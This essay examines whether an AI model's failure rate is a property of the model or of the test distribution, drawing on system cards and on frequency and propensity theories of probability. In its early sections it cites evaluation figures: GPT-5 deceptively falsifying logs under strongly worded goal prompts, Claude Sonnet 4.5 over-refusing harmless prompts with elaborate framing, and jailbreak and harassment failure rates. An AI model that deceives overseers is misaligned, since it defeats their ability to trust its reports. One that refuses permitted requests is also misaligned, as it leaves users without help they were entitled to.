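# Whether an AI Model's Failure Rate Belongs to the Model or to the Test Distribution

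## What a failure rate is calculated from

The failure rate of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the share of cases in which the model does something its evaluators count as a failure. Depending on the test, a failure may be a wrong answer, help with a harmful request, refusal of a harmless one, or a deceptive act by a model working through a task with software tools. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. A rate depends on which cases the evaluators chose as well as on the model, so the same model can fail in a small fraction of a percent of cases in one test and in nearly a fifth of them in another. Philosophers of probability have a related dispute over whether a probability describes a tendency in a thing or the frequency of an outcome within some class of cases.

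### The ingredients of a published rate

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5 reports a test in which evaluators sent harmful requests to several models and counted how often the response did not help with the harm. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help in 97.46% of cases, give or take 0.13 percentage points, so it failed in about 2.5%. To calculate that failure rate, the evaluators needed a configuration, a set of queries, sampled outputs, a grader and an average.

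Evaluators test a configuration, which is a model together with its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation), sampling settings, tools and safeguards. In this case the configuration had no system prompt and lacked the extra monitoring that Anthropic runs in production. When Anthropic tested the same model with the system prompt of Claude.ai, its consumer product, the failure rate was 1.21%, less than half the rate without a system prompt.

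The choice of configuration can even change which model has the lower failure rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but different safeguards. Without a system prompt, the shared model failed on 5.33% of harmful requests and Opus 5 failed on 3.66%. With the Claude.ai system prompts, the shared model failed on 0.47% and Opus 5 on 1.46%.

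Less conspicuous settings can also affect the failure rate. One is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Gemma-3N-E4B-it failed on safety prompts about 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) reports five execution failures in 300 outputs by DeepSeek models on mathematics problems under one cap on output length, and a larger cap removed all five. The count is small, and a difference this one-sided would arise by chance about 6% of the time, but it is a reason to record the cap with the rest of the configuration.

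A query is everything that the model receives before it answers or acts, including any earlier conversation. Anthropic's queries for the Opus figures spanned 16 policy areas and seven languages. A system prompt is also text that the model receives, so evaluators need a convention for separating the configuration from the query. Text that stays the same throughout the test belongs to the configuration, and text that varies from case to case belongs to the query. In Apollo Research's deception tests, reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 deceptively falsified logs at a rate of 3.4% when the system prompt stated its goal weakly and 21% when the prompt stated it strongly, with wording like "Your only goal is X; nothing else matters". An evaluator could treat the two wordings as two configurations or as two queries, as long as the choice is applied consistently.

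The calculation includes outputs because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The same configuration can pass on one run of a query and fail on the next, so a single output is only one sample from the range of possible outputs.

The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Graders make mistakes, which a reported rate has to allow for, but even a perfect grader has to apply some standard. Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as deliberately conservative. Many of the responses it flagged discouraged drug use but still counted as failures because they contained procedural detail. Standards also differ on how to count attempts that return nothing usable. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive domains, the share of such attempts ranged from zero to about 13% across 53 configurations,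 with a median of 1.1%. The benchmark's scoring method treats them as missing data. A user might well call them failures, and counting them that way would raise the failure rate by several percentage points for some configurations.

The last step is averaging. Anthropic reports its result as a share of prompts, so each prompt counts equally, and a policy area with twice as many prompts has twice the influence on the result. The model does not determine how the prompts are divided among policy areas.

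Because there are so many ingredients, a rate can move while the model stays put. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a failure rate of 1.49% on Claude.ai in July 2026, and Anthropic gave the same model 0.46% on the same product in September. The company puts such differences between cards down to routine updates of its evaluations. In 

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against directly comparing its scores with those in earlier cards, because the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time.

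### The formula

Write x for a query. The per-query failure probability, p(x), is the chance that one output of a fixed configuration to the fixed query x is a failure. If p(x) is 0.2, about 20 of every 100 independent outputs to that query will fail. The query distribution, D, is the set of weights that say how often each query occurs, in a test or in use. D(x) is the weight of query x, no weight is negative, and all the weights together add up to 1. The failure rate is then

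R(D) = Σ D(x) p(x)

where the sign Σ means "add up over all queries". Each query contributes its failure probability multiplied by its weight. The notation R(D) is a reminder that the rate takes a distribution as its input: change D and the same configuration has a different R.

Evaluators never observe p(x) directly. In the simplest test, they take n prompts, collect one output for each, and divide the number of failures by n. The result estimates R(D) for the distribution that gives each of the n prompts a weight of 1/n. Running the same prompts another hundred times brings the estimate closer to R(D) for that distribution, but it doesn't change the weights, so the estimate gets no closer to the rate under any other distribution.

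The failure profile is the function p, which gives a failure probability for every query. Very different profiles can have the same average. A configuration that fails 2% of the time on every query has a failure rate of 2% under any distribution. One that always fails on some queries and never on the rest has the same rate only if the distribution gives the failing queries a total probability of exactly 2%. Real profiles are uneven. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), for example, failures on templated questions clustered at a few values of certain parameters.

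Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, object to giving every test item the same weight. A test average is then more sensitive to failures on common kinds of case than on rare ones. If people appear in only a few of the images in a test set, a vision system's mistakes about people will barely change its score. They add that a system with 99% accuracy may have severe vulnerabilities hidden in the remaining 1%. An evaluator can address the weighting problem by changing D, but no choice of D will show how severe a failure is, because the grader has already reduced every output to failure or success.

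OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how much D alone can change a failure rate. On conversations that OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly, GPT-5.5 produced disallowed harassment content 17.8% of the time. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 write a new last turn for conversations that resembled recent user traffic, and estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate the harassment policy. The first figure is more than 300 times the second. OpenAI calls the traffic method experimental and sometimes significantly biased, so the ratio is rough, but only an extraordinary bias would account for most of it. OpenAI also cautions that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average traffic.

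### Two models and a changing mix

Suppose that queries come in two kinds, ordinary and hard. On ordinary queries model 1 fails 0.1% of the time and model 2 fails 0.5%. On hard queries model 1 fails 20% of the time and model 2 fails 10%. If h is the share of hard queries, the failure rates in percent are

R₁ = 0.1(1 − h) + 20h

R₂ = 0.5(1 − h) + 10h

Model 1 fails on 0.1% of easy queries and 20% of hard ones, while model 2 fails on 0.5% and 10%. If 1% of queries are hard, model 1's overall failure rate is 0.099% + 0.2% = 0.299% and model 2's is 0.495% + 0.1% = 0.595%, so model 1 looks about twice as safe. If half the queries are hard, the same models have rates of 10.05% and 5.25%, and model 2 looks about twice as safe.

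| Share of hard queries | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | Model 1 |
| 1% | 0.299% | 0.595% | Model 1 |
| about 3.8% | 0.87% | 0.87% | Equal |
| 10% | 2.09% | 1.45% | Model 2 |
| 50% | 10.05% | 5.25% | Model 2 |
| 100% | 20% | 10% | Model 2 |

Model 1 is better by 0.4 points on ordinary queries and worse by 10 points on hard ones. If h is the share of hard queries, the two models have the same overall failure rate when 0.4(1 − h) = 10h, which gives h = 0.4/10.4, or about 3.8%. This crossing point is low because the gap between the models is much larger on hard queries.

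Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports a real reversal of this kind in over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. On the baseline prompts, which people wrote by hand, Opus 4.6 refused 0.68% of the time and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.09%. Anthropic then generated a second set, with 5,000 harmless prompts for each of 14 policy areas, and experimented with adding elaborate justifications and academic framing. For instance, a plain question about how researchers measure unconscious bias became the same question from a graduate student writing a thesis. On this set, Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50%.

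The second set also differs in being English only and in omitting one category, high-yield explosives, which Opus 4.6 treated with particular caution. Language does not account for the reversal, because Sonnet 4.5 still had the lower rate on the English part of the baseline set, 0.04% against 0.37% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to the elaborate framing. Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a long backstory as a possible attempt to establish false legitimacy, while Opus 4.6 answered the underlying question. If the English baseline prompts are mixed with the second set, the models' ranking reverses when the second set makes up about 3.8% of the total, close to its share in the invented example.

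Anthropic called the second set "higher-difficulty", but it was harder than the first only for Sonnet 4.5 and was easier for Opus 4.6. Difficulty also varies by model when evaluators assemble queries with particular models in mind. For one jailbreak test (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), OpenAI used attacks that other AI models had generated against its past models. Those past models scored worse than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI notes was to be expected. The test concentrated on prompts where the older models' failure probabilities were likely to be high, so the size of Astra's lead partly reflects how OpenAI collected the prompts.

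### When the order holds for every distribution

Some comparisons survive any change of weights. Subtract one model's rate from the other's:

R₁(D) − R₂(D) = Σ D(x) [p₁(x) − p₂(x)]

A model's failure rate is the average of its failure probabilities on individual queries, weighted by the test distribution. If model 1 has the lower failure probability on every query, it therefore has the lower failure rate under every distribution. If the models tie on some queries and model 1 is lower on the rest, model 1's failure rate is never higher, and the two rates are equal only when all the weight falls on the tied queries. If each model is lower on at least one query, an evaluator can give either model the lower failure rate by putting nearly all the weight on a query where that model does better.

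There is reason to think that one strong model seldom has a lower failure probability than another on every query. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) compares five model runs on 423 questions that require web browsing. For 179 of the questions, at least one run was correct, and for 49 of those, only one was. If a single model had matched or beaten the others on every question, all 49 of those successes would have been its own, but the paper describes the models' successes as complementary. One run per model is weak evidence about p(x), since some of the 49 successes may have been luck.

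Developers sometimes claim a weaker kind of dominance, over groups of queries. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, handling harmful requests more safely and legitimate ones more helpfully. If unsafe help and needless refusal both count as failures, a model with lower failure rates on both groups has a lower overall rate for any mix of the two. This is guaranteed only if the mix within each group stays the same. Shifting the harmful requests towards one language or topic, for example, could still reverse the ranking.

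### Three questions about ownership

To ask whether a failure rate belongs to the model is to ask several things at once, and it helps to take them separately.

One question is whether p(x), the chance that the configuration fails on query x, belongs to the configuration. The mix of queries does not affect p(x), because the query is already fixed. But it is open to dispute whether a chance of this kind is a tendency that the configuration has before anyone runs it or a summary of how often its outputs fail over many runs. p(x) also depends on the grader's standard, since without one no output counts as a failure.

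Another question is whether R belongs to the configuration. R is calculated partly from D, and in a test somebody chose D. One view is that R(D) is still a fact about the configuration for any given D, much as fuel consumption in city traffic is a fact about a car. Another is that R(D) describes the configuration and the distribution together, so it is a mistake to attribute it to the configuration alone.

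The remaining question is whether evaluators have reason to treat one distribution as the default. If they did, they could speak of "the failure rate" without naming D each time, whether or not they thought the rate belonged to the model. The obvious candidate is the distribution of queries in actual use, but a model may have many uses. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) compares "Is this a good ML model?" with "Is this a good glass?". A glass for a toddler and a glass for serving wine to one's boss have to meet different standards, so the question has no answer until someone states the purpose. The paper also distinguishes evaluations of a learning algorithm from evaluations of a proposed application. Someone comparing algorithms may have good reason to prefer a distribution that no user will produce.

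## Frequency and propensity: two accounts of what the probability describes

Frequentists hold that a probability is a relative frequency, the number of times an outcome occurs divided by the number of trials. Propensity theorists hold that it is a tendency of the arrangement that produces the outcomes, and they treat frequencies as evidence of that tendency. Both accounts apply to p(x) and R(D), but they differ over what is required for either number to exist.

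### Probability as frequency

The mathematician Richard von Mises allowed a probability only relative to a *collective*, which is an infinite sequence of outcomes that meets two conditions. The relative frequency of each outcome has to approach a limit as the sequence grows. The order also has to be random, in the sense that no rule for choosing places in the sequence, made without looking at the outcomes there, picks out a subsequence with a different limit. The probability of failure is then the limit, as n grows, of

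(failures among the first n outputs) / n

Von Mises held that there is no probability without a collective, so he called the chance of one particular man's death "meaningless", as Eagle (2004) recalls in *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability*.

For p(x), the collective is an endless sequence of outputs from one configuration in response to one query, each produced in a new run. Von Mises's account assigns no probability to the next output by itself.

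R(D) needs a sequence in which the queries vary, so their order matters. Suppose a test has two prompts, and the configuration never fails on one and always fails on the other. If the evaluators alternate the prompts, the results run pass, fail, pass, fail, and the frequency of failure tends to 1/2. But this sequence is not a collective, because taking every second result gives a limit of 0 or 1. Drawing one of the two prompts at random each time makes the order random and keeps the limit at 1/2. So on von Mises's account, a failure rate on a fixed list of prompts becomes a probability only when the evaluators draw from the list at random.

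Rearranging an infinite sequence can also change its limiting frequency, a problem Eagle takes from the philosopher Alan Hájek, a leading critic of frequentism. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … contains infinitely many zeros and ones, so it can be rearranged as 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …, which lowers the frequency of ones from 1/2 to 1/3. In the two-prompt test, the evaluators would get the rearranged sequence by sending the safe prompt twice as often as the other, so rearranging the results amounts to changing D. This is less of a problem for outputs to a single query. Because the queries are all alike, someone could change the limiting frequency only by looking at the outputs and sorting them.

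Nobody will run a query forever, so frequentists have to explain how an infinite sequence relates to actual trials. *Finite frequentism* drops the infinite sequence and identifies the probability with the frequency in an actual, finite set of trials. On this view, the failure frequency in a test is the probability itself rather than an estimate of it. If evaluators run a query ten times and it fails twice, p(x) is exactly 0.2 relative to those ten runs. If they run it once, p(x) is 0 or 1, and if they never run it, there is no p(x).

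Eagle lists several consequences of this view that are hard to accept. A fair coin tossed an odd number of times in total cannot have had a probability of heads of one half, and a query run 25 times in total cannot have a p(x) of 0.5. Small samples also create spurious connections between unrelated things. To adapt one of Eagle's examples, suppose that 10 of 17 outputs are in German and 7 of the 17 are failures. Language and failure would be independent only if 7/17 of the German outputs failed, which is about 4.1 outputs. Since the number of failures must be whole, the finite frequentist has to call the two dependent, whatever the queries were about.

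*Hypothetical frequentism* defines p(x) as the frequency that would result if the trials went on forever. This gives p(x) a value even for queries nobody has run, but it is doubtful that there is any fact about what would result. If each output could pass or fail, an endless run of failures is possible even when p(x) is 0.2, and so is a sequence whose frequency never settles. A frequentist would naturally reply that such sequences have probability zero, by the law of large numbers. Eagle objects that this reply is circular, because the law is itself a statement about probabilities, which the frequentist is trying to explain.

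Steeger, in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, reports a rough consensus among philosophers of probability that frequentism does not work as an analysis of what probabilities are. Counting failures over a thousand runs still gives good evidence about p(x), whatever kind of probability p(x) turns out to be.

### Probability as a tendency of an arrangement

Karl Popper proposed the propensity account in the 1950s, partly to make sense of quantum mechanics and partly because of a puzzle about dice. The puzzle concerns a long sequence of throws with a loaded die that shows a six a quarter of the time, with one or two throws of a fair die mixed in. A frequentist who treats the whole sequence as the collective has to say that the fair die's probability of showing a six was about 1/4, though intuitively it was 1/6. Popper concluded that a probability depends on the physical conditions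 that generate an outcome, and that a sequence reveals the probability only when the same kind of conditions produce every outcome in it.

A test with mixed queries resembles the mixed sequence of throws. Its failure rate is correct as a frequency for the whole test, but may be far from the probability of failure on any particular query. In Popper's terms, changing the query changes the generating conditions, so the arrangement that produces p(x) includes both the configuration and the query.

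As Eagle describes it, Popper attributed the propensity to the whole system of die, thrower and surface rather than to the die alone, since the same die dropped from a millimetre above the table would not land at random. Similarly, a model's weights produce no outputs until a computer runs them on a query with some rule for choosing words. The propensity is a disposition of the whole arrangement, like the fragility of a glass, which the glass has even if nobody ever strikes it. This gives the propensity account an advantage over finite frequentism in AI evaluation, because a configuration can have a definite tendency to fail on a query that nobody has sent, and evaluators usually worry about such queries.

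Propensity theorists disagree about what the disposition is a disposition to do. On the *long-run* version, which Donald Gillies developed, an arrangement has a probability p of failure if it is disposed to produce failures with a relative frequency of p over a long run of repetitions. Mauricio Suárez, in *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* (2014), considers Gillies's theory the most accomplished of its kind. Such theories are meant to make probability statements directly testable by experiment. An evaluator who thinks p(x) is 0.02 can run the query several thousand times and compare the observed failure rate with 0.02.

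Eagle objects mainly that the long-run version has the same problems as hypothetical frequentism. The disposition is supposed to ensure the right frequency, but if each trial is a matter of chance, the wrong frequency remains possible. He also argues that a guaranteed long-run frequency would make the trials depend on one another, because later outcomes would have to compensate for unusual early ones. This second argument is sound for a finite run with a fixed total but weaker for an infinite one. A million consecutive failures at the start of an infinite sequence don't change its limit, so later outcomes need not compensate for them.

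On the *single-case* version, the disposition belongs to the individual trial. Ronald Giere described it as a tendency, of a certain strength, for a particular set-up to produce an outcome on that occasion. D. H. Mellor held that each trial displays a distribution of chances, which justifies a matching degree of belief in each outcome. Both accounts let us speak of the chance that the next output will fail, as users and regulators do.

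But a single-case tendency is hard to connect with evidence. Twenty failures in 1,000 runs are possible for any p(x) strictly between 0 and 1. Statisticians respond by calculating how improbable the record would be under each value. This calculation assumes that the strength of a tendency on one occasion should guide expectations about other occasions, and Eagle objects that the tendency theorist has not explained why it should.

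The single-case version also makes it hard to say what counts as part of the arrangement. Popper came to favour attributing the propensity to the entire state of the universe. Eagle points out that a machine that could have crushed the coin in mid-air, but did not, affects the chance of heads, and asks whether the coin's propensity also belongs partly to that machine. An output filter in an AI system raises the same question, because its ability to block a harmful answer changes the probability of failure even on the occasions when it lets the answer through. Counting safeguards as part of the configuration settles that case only by convention, since the single-case theory does not require it.

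### Where the queries come from

The arrangement for p(x) starts with the query x already given. R(D) is the probability of failure when the query is drawn from D, so an arrangement with R(D) as its propensity must also include something that produces queries with the weights in D.

Eagle illustrates the gap with a fair coin. Let B be the event that someone tosses the coin, and A the event that it lands heads. If the toss is taken as the experimental set-up, the probability of heads is one half. But the ordinary formula for the conditional probability of A given B divides the probability of both events by the probability of B, and it is unclear what propensity there is for a coin to be tossed. The coin itself has none. Likewise, a configuration has a tendency to fail when it receives x, but no tendency to receive x.

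Schwarz, in *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox*, offers a notation that keeps the two ideas apart. He writes the set-up as a subscript on the probability and uses the ordinary conditional bar only for events within a set-up. With c for the configuration and g for a process that generates queries with the weights in D, this gives

p(x) = P_{c,x}(failure)

R(D) = P_{c,g}(failure)

If g sometimes sends x, and affects the configuration only through the query it sends, then P_{c,g}(failure | x) also equals p(x). If g never sends x, the conditional probability is undefined under the ratio formula, but P_{c,x}(failure) still has a value. A configuration can therefore have a high failure probability on a query that nobody sends.

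Live traffic may supply a suitable g. A propensity theorist can regard the product, its configuration and the users who query it as one arrangement with a tendency to fail at some rate. This requires the users' behaviour to be stable enough that one day counts as a repetition of another. If a news event prompts many users to ask about an election, the generating conditions have changed, and the propensity may have changed with them.

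A hand-written test set has no such process behind it. Somebody wrote 500 prompts, and the evaluators gave each a weight of 1/500, but nothing in the world tended to send the prompts with those frequencies. The evaluators can create a generator by having a computer draw prompts from the list with equal chances. The configuration and the draw together then have a real propensity to fail at the rate R(D), but the evaluators chose the chances in the draw, and different chances would have given the same configuration a different rate. The people who wrote the test might also count as a generator, since they presumably tend to write some sorts of prompt more than others. They would have to write many more sets under the same instructions before anyone could learn what that tendency was.

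Tests that use a language model to write the prompts fall somewhere in between. Anthropic's procedure for generating its second set of harmless prompts could in principle be repeated, so a theorist could assign a propensity to the procedure and the tested model together. But that propensity would describe failures only under that procedure, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more of the generated prompts than of the human-written ones.

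### Humphreys's paradox

Conditional probabilities can be reversed. If there is a probability of failure given a certain kind of query, by Bayes' theorem there is also a probability of that kind of query given a failure. Causal tendencies don't reverse in this way, and in the 1980s the philosopher Paul Humphreys used this difference to argue that propensities cannot be probabilities.

Schwarz retells one of Humphreys's examples. A source emits a photon towards a half-silvered mirror. The photon has a 0.5 chance of hitting the mirror, and if it does, it may pass through. Passing through happens later and cannot influence whether the photon hits, so the propensity to hit should be 0.5 whatever happens afterwards. But a photon can only pass through the mirror if it has hit it, so the probability that it hit, given that it passed through, is 1. These two values contradict each other if they are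 values of the same quantity.

The corresponding case in AI testing is an everyday one. A company finds a failure in its logs and asks how probable it is that a hard query was behind it. Take the invented model 1, which fails on 0.1% of ordinary queries and 20% of hard ones. If 1% of queries are hard, the probability that a failure came from a hard query is

(0.01 × 0.20) / 0.00299 ≈ 0.67

If half the queries are hard, the answer is about 0.995. Both are ordinary probabilities that a company could use to decide which prompts to review. But the failed output has no tendency to produce the query that came before it, so on a strictly causal reading these probabilities are not propensities.

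Schwarz thinks the paradox comes from confusing two uses of "given". The claim that the photon has a 0.5 chance of hitting the mirror, whether or not it passes through, describes what a set-up tends to produce. The claim that the photon certainly hit the mirror if it passed through describes how two outcomes of one set-up are related. That probability is the propensity to produce both outcomes divided by the propensity to produce the second, passing through. In the AI case, users and configuration form one set-up, which has a tendency to produce hard queries followed by failures and a tendency to produce failures of any kind. The figure of 0.67 is the first tendency divided by the second, so no influence has to run backwards in time.

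Eagle had considered replies of this sort and doubted that they help. He argues that if propensities are only a system's tendencies to produce combinations of outcomes, the theory does little more than restate the probability calculus. This is a fair objection to an analysis meant to explain what probability is. It matters less in AI testing, where we can describe the physical process in which someone sends a query and a computer then calculates an answer. But Schwarz's reply does require a process that generates prompts. A hand-written test set has no propensity to produce hard prompts, so the share of failures that came from hard prompts is just a proportion calculated from the set and can't be derived from such a propensity.

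In *Propensities and pragmatism* (2013), Suárez rejects what he calls the identity thesis, the claim that propensities are probabilities. He returns to the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who wrote of a die's "would-be" decades before Popper. On this view, a propensity is a property that explains the probabilities but is not itself one of them. Humphreys's argument then no longer applies, because reversing a probability doesn't require a reversed propensity. A drawback is that the propensity no longer has to be a number between 0 and 1. Eagle discusses a similar two-level proposal, in which only some probabilities have a propensity of their own, and asks what would then make the others obey the axioms of probability.

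### When the same query always gets the same output

Language models build an answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. Suppose that the rule always picks the likeliest token and that the computation is perfectly reproducible. The same query then gets the same output every time. If the grader is consistent too, p(x) is 1 for the queries on which that output is a failure and 0 for all others. With F for the set of failing queries, the formula for the failure rate becomes

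R(D) = Σ D(x), added up over the queries in F

The failure rate is now the weight of the failing queries. Temperature 0 corresponds to this rule, so under these assumptions Gemma-3N-E4B-it's failure rate at that setting would be the share of prompts on which it always fails. The query determines the output, so any uncertainty about whether the next output will fail is uncertainty about which query will arrive.

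Giere and Mellor both hold that a deterministic set-up has only trivial propensities, of 0 or 1. Eagle treats this as a reason to reject their theories. People assign probabilities to coins, dice and roulette wheels without checking whether physics is deterministic, and classical statistical mechanics assigns non-trivial probabilities to systems with deterministic laws. He argues that a theory that disallows these uses is not a theory of probability.

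The objection has less force against deterministic decoding, because the query x includes everything that matters to the result. When people give a coin toss a probability of one half, they leave its exact speed and height out of the description. If the description included everything relevant, the probability would also be 0 or 1. A query can be described just as loosely, for example as "a question about medicine doses". A deterministic configuration can fail on 3% of such questions, but that figure depends on how often each particular question is asked, so it is an R(D) for a narrower D.

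The assumption of reproducibility can fail even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and a server may change the order depending on how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one is selected. Then p(x) can lie between 0 and 1, and the arrangement that produces it includes the load on the server.

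Most products don't always take the likeliest token. They sample, which means drawing each token at random according to the calculated probabilities, often after the temperature setting has adjusted them. Suppose that a model answering a harmful request starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1. After "Sorry" the answer turns out harmful 2% of the time, and after "Sure" 80% of the time. Then

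p(x) = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.098

With sampling, the model fails on nearly one output in ten, but if decoding always picked the most likely token, the same model would start with "Sorry" every time and most probably never fail on this request.

A propensity account suits a sampled model well. Anyone with the weights could in principle calculate p(x), the probability of failure on input x, without running a trial, by adding up the probabilities of all the outputs that count as failures, whereas nobody can read a coin's chance of heads off the metal. There are far too many possible outputs to do this in practice, but p(x) would still have a definite value before the first run. However, the calculated probabilities only become chances of anything when a sampler draws tokens according to them.

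The sampler is where determinism can return. Ordinary software usually draws with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that starts from a number called the seed and calculates a sequence that looks random. The same query with the same seed gives the same output, if everything else is reproducible. Let f(x, s) be 1 if seed s leads to a failure on query x, and 0 if it does not. If there are S seeds and each is equally likely, then

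p(x) = (1/S) Σ f(x, s), added up over all the seeds

So p(x), like R(D), is an average over a distribution, but of seeds rather than queries. If only the complete physical situation has a propensity, then every run has a propensity to fail of either 0 or 1, as it did without sampling.

The accounts now come apart, as the following values show for a query on which a tenth of the seeds lead to failure.

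| How the configuration picks tokens | Single-case tendency to fail | Long-run propensity to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-random, same seed every time | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Pseudo-random, new seed for each run | 0 or 1 on each run | 0.1 |
| Random numbers from a quantum device | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If an engineer replaced the pseudo-random generator with a quantum device, neither users nor evaluators could tell from the outputs. Yet the single-case theorist would have to say that the configuration had just acquired a chance of failing that it previously lacked. It is more sensible to keep the long-run reading of p(x) and agree with Eagle, who follows Peter Clark, that determinism ought to be irrelevant to what probability means.

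In principle, p(x) depends on the choice of seeds just as R(D) depends on the choice of queries, and an evaluator could try out seeds beforehand and use only those that lead to failure. But the designers of these generators set out to make the seed irrelevant to the statistics, so when p(x) is 0.1, someone who uses seeds 1 to 1,000 and someone who uses seeds 5,001 to 6,000 should get frequencies within about three percentage points of each other. Users don't care which seed the server picks, either. They do care which queries the model fails on, and the choice of queries can change the failure rate a great deal. OpenAI's two sets of conversations gave GPT-5.5 very different harassment rates, and the evaluators had good reasons to use each. Since there is an obvious default for averaging over seeds but not over queries, p(x) has a better claim than R(D) to describe the configuration.

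### The reference class problem

Hans Reichenbach, a frequentist, observed that a single event belongs to many classes and that each may give it a different probability. A man who smokes and swims regularly belongs to the class of smokers, which has one death rate, and to the class of regular swimmers, which has another. If the class is narrowed until it fits him perfectly, he is its only member and it has no informative frequency. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the reference class problem.

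The same difficulty arises with a single conversation with an AI model. A user's message might resemble OpenAI's difficult conversations, on which GPT-5.5 often produced disallowed harassment, and also be part of ordinary traffic, where the model rarely did. To estimate how likely the next answer is to go wrong, the user can put the message in either class, or in a narrower one such as messages in Portuguese about a former colleague.

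Hájek argues that the physical situation does not by itself determine the right reference class, although propensity theorists hoped it would. Many philosophers had regarded the reference class problem as a problem for frequentists alone. If one event can count as a trial of several kinds of experimental set-up, the long-run propensity theory gives it a different propensity for each set-up. For example, a message counts as a trial of both "this configuration receiving this exact text" and "this configuration receiving whatever users send it".

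Single-case theories that derive propensities from physical symmetries also have a version of the problem, because the propensity depends on how the theory divides up the possible results. Eagle illustrates this with two tosses of a coin. On one theory, there are four equally likely results, so the probability of two heads is 1/4. On another, the order of the tosses doesn't matter and there are only three equally likely results (two heads, one of each, and two tails), so the probability is 1/3. Quantum physics requires the second way of counting for some particles.

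Theories like Giere's avoid the choice of a reference class by treating each trial, in full detail, as its own class. Colin Howson pointed out that no trial then provides information about any other. If the arrangement includes the seed, the time of day and the state of the server, an evaluator who has watched 1,000 failures has learnt about 1,000 arrangements that will never occur again. To learn anything about the next run, the evaluator has to decide which details to ignore, and that means choosing a reference class.

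Hájek extends the argument beyond frequencies and propensities. The classical account divides the number of favourable cases by the number of equally possible ones, so it needs a way of dividing up the cases. The logical account makes probability a relation to evidence, so it must specify which evidence. Those who understand probability as degree of belief face the problem if they require beliefs to fit the facts, because they must then say which frequency a belief should fit. Some versions of these accounts avoid the problem, but in Hájek's view they do so by leaving unclear why probability should guide decisions.

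The problem has practical consequences in medicine. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* discusses a doctor who tells a patient that he has a 10% chance of a stroke within five years. The paper agrees with Hájek and argues that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should shape the doctor's degree of belief, and that calling the 10% a propensity does not remove that difficulty.

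Not everyone accepts that the reference class problem is universal. Albert (2007), in *The propensity theory*, claims to solve both this problem and Humphreys's paradox by restating propensities in terms of Judea Pearl's theory of causation and considering them from a decision-maker's standpoint. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish finding one individual's probability from making predictions about many individuals at once. They argue that scale makes the second task easier, though the difficulty about a single case remains. Published failure rates describe large numbers of cases, so this more hopeful conclusion applies to much of AI evaluation, but it is less helpful to a user who asks about one message.

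Hájek's remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. The man's chance of dying must then be stated given some condition, such as that he smokes, and the chances for different classes no longer conflict because their conditions differ. The practical problem of which condition to use remains. The notation R(D) includes the condition by naming the distribution, whereas a press release that gives "a failure rate of 2%" leaves it out. For p(x), stating the exact query and the configuration mostly settles the choice of class, and nobody has a reason to single out most of the details still missing, such as the seed.

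### Is the propensity intrinsic to the model?

Popper introduced propensities as relational properties of whole experimental arrangements. A failure rate that is a propensity in his sense therefore belongs to the model, the settings, the query and, for R(D), the source of the queries, taken together. AI evaluators also use "propensity" for what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. This use easily suggests that a measured rate is intrinsic to the model, which Popper's theory does not support. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings, such as its mass.

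A defender of the intrinsic view can answer that the disposition still resides in the configuration and that the rest of the arrangement only triggers it. A glass is fragile even though something has to strike it before it breaks. A configuration could likewise have a disposition to fail with probability 0.2 when it receives query x, and another disposition for each other query. Together these dispositions make up its failure profile. If the standard for what counts as a failure is fixed, this is a good case for saying that the profile belongs to the configuration.

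The same argument applies to R(D), so it proves less than its defender wants. The configuration is disposed to fail at a rate of 2% on queries from one distribution and 10% on queries from another. It has such a disposition for every possible distribution, all equally real and fixed by the failure profile. Nothing in the configuration makes one of these rates *the* failure rate. A published figure of 2% is intrinsic to the configuration only in the sense that breaking in 2% of drops from a particular height onto a particular floor is intrinsic to a glass.

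Attributing a failure probability to the model itself, rather than to its configuration, needs a further argument. Eagle compares two ways of preventing a drug's side effect. A chemist can change the drug so that it no longer tends to cause the effect, or add a second substance that blocks it. Patients are equally safe either way, but in the second case the drug keeps its tendency to cause the effect. A developer can likewise train a model not to give harmful answers or add a filter that blocks them. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, so a failure probability measured on one need not hold for the other, and neither probability can simply be attributed to the weights.

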